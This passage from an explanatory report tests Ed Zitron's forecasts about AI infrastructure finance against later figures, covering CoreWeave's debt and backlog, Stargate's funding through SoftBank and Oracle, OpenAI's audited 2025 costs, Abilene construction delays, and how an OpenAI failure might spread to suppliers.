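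That was more than CoreWeave's revenue for 2024, as Zitron warned. But the company was growing so fast that the full year was a poor guide to what it could pay. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and depreciation, was $1.2 billion for 2024, with $486 million of that in the last quarter. At that rate, it would earn $1.9 billion a year, almost enough to service both loans without bringing any more chips online. That would leave nothing for its other debts or for expansion, so it still needed new lenders.

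### Where the $863 million loss came from

Zitron calculated that CoreWeave spent $1.43 for every dollar it earned, and attributed all spending beyond its running costs to interest and fees. The accounts don't support that explanation. CoreWeave made an operating profit of $324 million in 2024, after depreciation. It paid $361 million in net interest and recorded $119 million in tax, while other income added $48 million. These items alone would have produced a loss of about $108 million.

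The other $756 million was an accounting adjustment that used no cash. CoreWeave had given some investors the right to acquire its shares, and as the shares became more valuable, it had to record a larger liability. Most of the loss therefore reflected a rise in the company's value. The adjustment was almost zero by the last quarter of 2024, when the net loss was $51 million.

The operating profit is also somewhat suspect, because it depends on how quickly CoreWeave assumes its equipment will lose value. Depreciation and amortization came to $863 million in 2024, coincidentally the same as the net loss. If the true cost of aging equipment had been 38% higher, the operating profit would have disappeared. Zitron was right to focus on GPUs wearing out and becoming obsolete, but no one could tell from the 2024 accounts how fast that would happen.

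### What $440 million from other customers meant

The $440 million that Zitron called "pathetic" was nearly twice CoreWeave's total revenue for 2023, which was $229 million. It is also a poor measure of how many companies wanted AI computing. CoreWeave generally orders chips only after a customer has signed for them, so its revenue depends on which contracts it chose to fill first. A supplier that commits most of its chips to Microsoft has few left for other customers. Smaller customers could also go to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or another rental company.

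Zitron applied the same inference to those larger companies and doubted that any hyperscaler could be making more than $3 billion or $4 billion a year from AI computing. By his own later figures, Microsoft took in about $34 billion from it in fiscal 2026. Some of that revenue came from growth after he wrote, but one supplier's smaller customers were clearly a bad basis for estimating the whole market.

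CoreWeave did depend on a few buyers, and if Zitron identified the second one correctly, its chip supplier was also one of its main customers. Its take-or-pay contracts require customers to pay a minimum amount even if they leave the chips idle, so Zitron went too far in thinking that big customers could cancel "on a whim". The contracts protect CoreWeave only if the customer can pay and CoreWeave delivers on time.

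### Core Scientific and the matching gigawatts

Zitron found it "extremely suspicious" that CoreWeave and Core Scientific both reported about 1.3 gigawatts of contracted power, and he suspected that CoreWeave was relying on Core Scientific for all of it. The match was almost certainly a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. Core Scientific's 1,317 megawatts covered its whole business, including bitcoin mining. CoreWeave's 1.3 gigawatts covered its agreements with all its data center providers, and Core Scientific accounted for just over 500 megawatts of that total.

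A supplier of roughly 40% of the total could still do a lot of damage by being late. Zitron also asked how Core Scientific would afford $1.14 billion of planned construction. By the figures he quoted, CoreWeave had agreed to reimburse $899 million of it, leaving about $241 million for Core Scientific, which had $836 million in cash. Core Scientific could therefore cover its share, but the reimbursement added to CoreWeave's bills.

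His worry about construction proved justified. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because of delays at Core Scientific's data center in Denton, Texas, one of the projects Zitron had questioned. CoreWeave had agreed in July to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion in shares, which would have given it control of the developer's sites, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down in October. By November, CoreWeave was building its own site in Pennsylvania to rely less on outside developers, according to Parameter.

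### The listing and the results since

Investors were less enthusiastic about the listing than CoreWeave had hoped. It first planned to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each to raise $2.5 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave sets terms for $2.5 billion IPO* (2025). It ended up selling 37.5 million shares at $40, according to MT Newswires' *CoreWeave Prices IPO at $40 per Share* (2025). The sale raised $1.5 billion, of which CoreWeave received $1.42 billion. Nvidia, which sells CoreWeave its chips, also helped finance the company by buying $250 million of the shares, a sixth of the offering.

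CoreWeave planned to use about $1 billion of the proceeds to repay a separate loan and to set aside another $500 million as security for the second of its two large loans. It estimated that it would have about $110 million less cash to spend freely after the listing than before. Zitron had expected a sale of around $4 billion, which he thought might keep the company going for a year. CoreWeave raised much less but survived because it could keep borrowing.

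CoreWeave lost $315 million in the first quarter of 2025. In the third quarter, when Zitron's six months ended, it reported an operating profit and a smaller net loss. Revenue then rose much further, but so did interest expense (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million*, 2026; Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026).

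| Quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Net interest | Net loss | Interest as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | $747 million | $113 million | $149 million | $51 million | 20% |
| January to March 2025 | $982 million | −$27 million | $264 million | $315 million | 27% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.36 billion | $52 million | $311 million | $110 million | 23% |
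| July to September 2026 | $3.66 billion | $207 million | $846 million | $709 million | 23% |

CoreWeave also built more than Zitron thought it could pay for. By June 2026 it had 1.5 gigawatts of active power, according to The Energy Mag, more than the 1.3 gigawatts it had under contract when he wrote. It expected capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 alone, about the same amount he had said it could not find for all its commitments.

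CoreWeave's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfill, also grew. It was $15.1 billion at the end of 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that it nearly doubled in a single quarter to $55.6 billion in September 2025. A year later it had reached $132.5 billion. This growth is hard to reconcile with a shortage of demand.

At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for about 85% of CoreWeave's backlog, but by September none accounted for more than about 35%, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. New orders included up to $14.2 billion from Meta and a $6.5 billion expansion of OpenAI's contract.

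CoreWeave is much less dependent on Microsoft as a result, but it has taken on more counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a contract will not pay). Microsoft can easily afford its bills, while OpenAI has to keep raising money to pay its suppliers. To win OpenAI's business, CoreWeave gave it $350 million of CoreWeave shares alongside their first contract, which is worth up to $11.9 billion. CoreWeave deducts the value of those shares from the revenue it will report.

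CoreWeave's accounts still support Zitron's concern about debt. Its operating profit covered 90% of its interest in 2024 but only 24% in the third quarter of 2026. Part of the shortfall comes from growth, since the company borrows and pays rent on new sites before customers start paying for them. If the contracts are profitable, the shortfall should narrow once expansion slows. This is untested because expansion has not yet slowed.

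### Lenders trust the contracts more than the company

CoreWeave's debt rose from $35.6 billion in June 2026 to $46.9 billion in September. Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that on October 14, the company's shares fell 15.5% and its bond yields rose above 15%. Some of these bonds had yielded 9.675% when CoreWeave issued them in June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Insuring $1 million of the company's debt against default now cost over $100,000 a year, based on figures in KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses*.

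High inflation figures had set off the selling by raising fears of higher interest rates, which hurt heavily indebted companies most. Chief executive Michael Intrator told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally". The shares lost more than 40% over October, then rose more than 7% in after-hours trading when CoreWeave published its results in November, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026).

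CoreWeave could still borrow against its customers' contracts at rates far below the 15% bond yield, which looks even worse than the rate on its first loan. The first loan charged 9.62 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight lending, while a later one charged only 2.25 points above it. The later loan was for $8.5 billion and had an investment-grade rating, meaning that a rating agency considered default unlikely, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). If CoreWeave drew all of it, the lower margin would save more than $600 million a year compared with the first loan's.

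The interest rate CoreWeave pays depends heavily on the customer behind the contract. When it borrowed $3.1 billion to serve two customers without investment-grade ratings, it paid 4.5 points above SOFR, twice the margin of the $8.5 billion loan. Even so, investors wanted to lend more than CoreWeave was seeking. Lenders therefore did not keep demanding rates as high as those Blackstone and Magnetar had charged, which Zitron had called "mob-like".

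In November 2026 CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. It was planning another loan backed by contracts, at an expected interest rate of 7% to 7.5%, and anticipated about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. It had also set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. These plans let it avoid borrowing at 15%, but they make new construction depend more on customers paying early and shareholders accepting a smaller stake.

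### When the contracts end

Refinancing got CoreWeave past the payments that Zitron expected to overwhelm it from October 2025. Losing Microsoft alone would no longer cause the company to fail, either. But CoreWeave still bears the cost of its old GPUs losing value, which more borrowing can't prevent.

Zitron noted that the rent for an H100, the Nvidia chip that secured the first loan, had fallen from between $4.70 and $8 an hour in late 2023 to $1.90 in March 2025. A chip rented around the clock would bring in about $41,000 a year at $4.70 but less than $17,000 at $1.90. He expected the fall in rents to erode the value of the lenders' collateral. Lower rents don't immediately reduce CoreWeave's earnings, because its customers have already agreed their prices, but they do affect earnings when a contract ends and CoreWeave has to rent the same chips to someone else.

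Until 2026, CoreWeave's delayed draw loans avoided most of this problem because the customer contracts lasted at least as long as the debt. But the $2.6 billion loan it arranged that summer runs for about five years, longer than the contracts behind it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Once those contracts end, repayment will depend on what used chips can earn, which could fall when new ones are no longer scarce.

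## Who would pay for Stargate (2025 onward)

On January 21, 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, President Donald Trump announced Stargate with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. The partners planned to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers in the US. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, promised to "immediately start deploying" $100 billion and to reach the full sum within four years. Oracle and MGX, an investment fund backed by the United Arab Emirates, were the other funders.

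The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already under construction. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, builds and runs the data centers. Oracle leases them from Crusoe for 15 years and supplies the Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle. OpenAI's payments are supposed to cover Oracle's chips and its rent to Crusoe, whose lenders rely on that rent. This arrangement doesn't require a company called Stargate, and Zitron wrote in *How OpenAI Kills Oracle* (2026) that nobody had formed one in the 15 months since the announcement.

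### The money Zitron could not find

In *Power Cut*, Zitron pointed out that OpenAI and SoftBank had each pledged $18 billion or $19 billion to Stargate, and argued that neither had the money. OpenAI was counting on a new funding round, mostly from SoftBank, and SoftBank was planning to borrow $16 billion to invest in AI. He developed the argument in *OpenAI Is A Systemic Risk To The Tech Industry* (Where's Your Ed At, April 2025). By then OpenAI had announced a $40 billion round, but only $10 billion was due that spring, and part of the rest depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit company by the end of the year.

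| Zitron's estimate | How he reached it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank has committed $52 billion to $62 billion | $30 billion to $40 billion for the funding round, $19 billion for Stargate, $3 billion for OpenAI's software | SoftBank will have to pay its whole Stargate pledge; only one year of software spending counts |
| SoftBank can borrow $57 billion | 25% of holdings worth $229 billion, a limit SoftBank set itself | Existing debt doesn't count toward the limit |
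| OpenAI will spend at least $28 billion in 2025 | $2.25 of costs per dollar of revenue, times forecast revenue of $12.7 billion | Costs rise in step with revenue |
| Abilene will cost $30 billion | $25 million a megawatt, times 1,200 megawatts | A former Microsoft energy executive's rule of thumb fits this site |

SoftBank had much less room to borrow than Zitron thought. By the figures in *Power Cut*, it had $31 billion in cash and $29 billion of net debt (debt minus cash), so its total debt was about $60 billion. Since that is already more than $57 billion, the $57 billion limit must apply to net debt, which left room to borrow about $28 billion.

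Borrowing to buy OpenAI shares would also have raised the limit by adding to SoftBank's holdings. If *x* is the most it could newly borrow, in billions of dollars, then 29 + *x* = 0.25 × (229 + *x*), which gives about $38 billion. Spending cash wouldn't have helped, because that raises net debt too. To pay $52 billion, SoftBank needed its holdings to rise in value or had to sell some of them, as Zitron expected.

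SoftBank announced at the end of December 2025 that it had completed its investment in the round. It had sold its entire Nvidia stake for $5.8 billion in October. Zitron was right about the strain on SoftBank's finances, but the company could sell assets more easily than he had feared.

He also doubted that OpenAI could become a for-profit company in time, because he thought it would effectively have to dissolve itself and transfer or sell its assets. OpenAI completed the conversion in 2025 without dissolving the nonprofit, which took a stake in the new company.

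### What OpenAI spent

In June 2026, Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. They allow a direct test of his forecast. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |
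| Costs per dollar of revenue | $3.37 | $2.60 |

OpenAI spent even more than Zitron had predicted, but its costs per dollar of revenue fell, while he had assumed they would stay the same. His forecast came fairly close because he started from press reports that put 2024 costs at only $9 billion. If he had used the audited figure, his method would have given costs of about $43 billion for 2025.

The eightfold increase in his headline refers to the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which reached $38.5 billion. A $41.6 billion accounting adjustment, partly offset by losses assigned to other owners, inflated that loss. The operating loss, a better measure of the business, grew about 2.4 times.

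OpenAI also burned less cash than Zitron expected. He predicted that it would burn at least $14 billion in 2025, but *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) puts the figure at $8.5 billion, citing the *Financial Times*. An operating loss can be much larger than cash burn because it includes non-cash costs such as stock compensation. OpenAI ended 2025 with nearly $25 billion in cash, although Zitron had said $20 billion was the "absolute maximum" it would have available during the year.

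One of his smaller doubts held up better. SoftBank had promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's technology, and Zitron found no proof that it had begun to pay. The accounts show that it paid $867 million in 2025.

### How much of Abilene is running

The Abilene campus was late, as Zitron had predicted. Under the schedule he cited in April 2025, the first 200 megawatts would be ready by mid-2025 and all 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. Oracle (2025) described the campus as "already up and running" in a September fact sheet, but Zitron reported the following month that only one of its eight buildings was working.

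Independent estimates were also too optimistic for a while. In spring 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counted four buildings in operation. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut the count to two on April 22, after an Oracle post implied that only 200 megawatts were running. The third and fourth buildings were due in March but still weren't online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Amazon started building a site for Anthropic in Indiana at around the same time as Abilene, and that site passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, so delays on this scale were avoidable.

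On November 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the computers at Abilene had 824 megawatts of power, four times as much as in April. With cooling and other equipment included, that is roughly the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the whole campus. Epoch AI bases its estimate on satellite images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment. According to Scott (2026) in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, Oracle was slightly more cautious three weeks later, reporting that construction was nearly complete. OpenAI had already trained one of its Astra models there.

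In April 2026 Zitron predicted that Abilene would not be finished before April 2027, which now looks too pessimistic. He also thought it unrealistic to expect Crusoe, which did not appear to have built an AI data center before, to build what OpenAI needed. Crusoe was slow, but it has built most or all of the Abilene campus.

Zitron originally estimated the cost at $30 billion, close to Epoch AI's $31.2 billion. But Epoch AI probably applied a standard rate instead of using actual bills, because its figure works out to about $38 million per megawatt of computer power, the same as in its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, which covers a second Texas site.

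Zitron later raised his estimate several times. He put the cost of a gigawatt at $32.5 billion in September 2025 and $50 billion in October. By April 2026 he thought Abilene would cost more than $58 billion, though he also reported that its first two buildings would cost a little over $10 billion. At that rate, all eight buildings would cost about $40 billion.

### From SoftBank's pledge to Oracle's debt

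In July 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had reduced Stargate's near-term goal to one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. But that summer OpenAI and Oracle agreed on another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. Fortune (2025) reported that in September the two companies and SoftBank named five more sites, which brought the plans to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. SoftBank said that one of the five, its site in Lordstown, Ohio, would not be a full data center.

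Zitron's totals grew with the announcements. In September 2025, he estimated in *OpenAI Needs A Trillion Dollars In The Next Four Years* that OpenAI needed at least $500 billion for its own operations and that its partners would have to raise another $432 billion. A month later, Where's Your Ed At published *OpenAI Needs $400 Billion In The Next 12 Months*. OpenAI had promised to deploy a first gigawatt of chips from each of Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD in the second half of 2026. Zitron priced each gigawatt at $50 billion and added $200 billion toward later Broadcom capacity, $40 billion for rented computing and a little over $10 billion for other costs.

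Half of that total, $200 billion, was for data centers due by the end of 2029, so it didn't belong in a 12-month estimate. Zitron estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity takes two and a half years to build, so most of this spending could wait until 2027. He also counted what partners might pay as money that OpenAI needed to find. His claims about the timetable were better supported, since in November 2026 Oracle was still waiting for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems to be handed over at Stargate sites.

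*How OpenAI Kills Oracle* shifted Zitron's concern about Stargate's financing from SoftBank to Oracle. He reported that OpenAI and SoftBank had put no capital into Stargate, apart from SoftBank's Ohio factory and a project by its subsidiary SB Energy. He wrote that Oracle and its backers were paying for every site, which is slightly too strong because Epoch AI expected SoftBank to own the hardware at two of them. SoftBank also became a landlord in August 2026, when OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

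So Zitron had good reason to doubt the two $19 billion pledges, but he was wrong to think construction depended on them.

Zitron put the cost of Oracle's planned 7.1 gigawatts at about $340 billion, based on a TD Cowen analyst's estimate of $44 million per megawatt. That rate gives about $312 billion. His total instead matches the $48 million per megawatt he had worked out from the first buildings at Abilene. Either total is more than 16 times Oracle's quarterly revenue of $19.3 billion. By his count, Oracle had already taken on more than $100 billion of debt.

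### The case for building in phases

Supporters of Stargate argue that nobody needed to have $500 billion in hand at the start. Developers usually raise money for one site at a time, and lenders advance it as work proceeds. Rent from finished buildings then helps repay the loans. If demand weakens, the partners can leave later phases unbuilt.

Much of Stargate's funding has come from loans. JPMorgan and Mitsubishi UFJ led $38 billion of loans to the developer Vantage for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. By April 2026 they had sold nearly all of this debt to other lenders, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Zitron that there wasn't enough capital for everything OpenAI had promised, but enough to continue for a while.

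Some of Oracle's customers also pay for chips in advance or supply their own. These arrangements cover $75 billion of hardware, which Oracle says "substantially reduces" the money it must raise. In September, Oracle (2026) reported that its operations brought in $23 billion of cash in one quarter, more than its entire revenue. Customers paying ahead probably explain this. Once construction and equipment are included, Oracle still spent $5 billion more than it took in, and it sold $20 billion of new shares.

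In November, Oracle said it had secured all the capital it needed for its current investment plan. It expects to generate spare cash again in the second half of fiscal 2028, and more than $30 billion a year by fiscal 2029. These forecasts depend on its customers paying. Outside lenders can spread the cost of a building over many years, but they expect the tenant to cover it eventually. Oracle's lease at Abilene lasts 15 years, while its $300 billion contract with OpenAI lasts five.

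Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Zitron also reported that lenders were uneasy about funding a 700-megawatt extension at Abilene for Oracle. Microsoft took the extension instead. This supports his view that lenders' patience with Oracle is limited, but it also shows that another tenant was available.

### If OpenAI could not pay

Zitron's most serious claim in April 2025 was that OpenAI's failure would spread to its suppliers. He expected Oracle to lose at least $1 billion in payments owed to Crusoe, plus whatever it had spent on chips. CoreWeave would lose the contract its growth depended on and "collapse". Crusoe and CoreWeave's builder, Core Scientific, would then lose their tenants. Nvidia would lose CoreWeave's orders, which Luria estimated at $8 billion in 2024, or just over 6% of Nvidia's revenue.

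Oracle is now far more exposed than it was then. Its backlog was $664 billion in September 2026, and OpenAI's $300 billion contract could account for up to 45% of it. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent and interest on sites built for a single customer. It could find other customers if computing capacity were still scarce, but OpenAI's failure might also reduce demand elsewhere.

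CoreWeave is less dependent on OpenAI than Zitron expected. Its OpenAI contracts were worth up to $22.4 billion, or at most 17% of its September 2026 backlog. Losing those contracts could still be very damaging because CoreWeave has such large debts. Crusoe and Core Scientific have some protection because their tenants, Oracle and CoreWeave respectively, would owe rent even if OpenAI disappeared.

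The link to Nvidia was the weakest. Losing 6% of revenue would hurt Nvidia's share price, but the company keeps more than half its revenue as profit and would easily survive. A wider fall in orders would be much worse.

Zitron compared this with Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in 2008 set off a global financial crisis. He noted that Lehman wasn't the largest bank either, and that its failure spread through the companies connected to it. But Lehman depended on short-term loans that it had to renew constantly, so it ran out of money within days once lenders lost confidence. OpenAI has raised much of its money from shareholders, who can't demand it back. Its suppliers would lose income over months or years, which would give them some time to find other customers. The telecom crash of 2001 is a closer comparison, because equipment makers had lent money to customers who then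 failed. But the risk to banks and bond investors has grown since Zitron wrote, because they have lent tens of billions of dollars for data centers that OpenAI is supposed to use.

OpenAI's risk of failure depends on whether its revenue can catch up with its bills. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but adjusted losses also widened (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI won't owe that much until Oracle has built the capacity, and by then OpenAI's revenue may be far higher. *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (EconoTimes) reports unverified projections of $105 billion in revenue by 2027, with cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027.

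These projections fit Zitron's April 2025 estimate that OpenAI would need at least $40 billion a year. He thought nobody besides SoftBank was willing to provide it, but in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion up front and $35 billion if certain conditions are met. OpenAI still needs much more. In late 2025 HSBC projected a shortfall of $207 billion by 2030, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the *Financial Times* has since reported internal projections of about $278 billion in cash burn from 2026 through 2030. In December 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That would cover a little over five months of spending at the rate projected for 2026.
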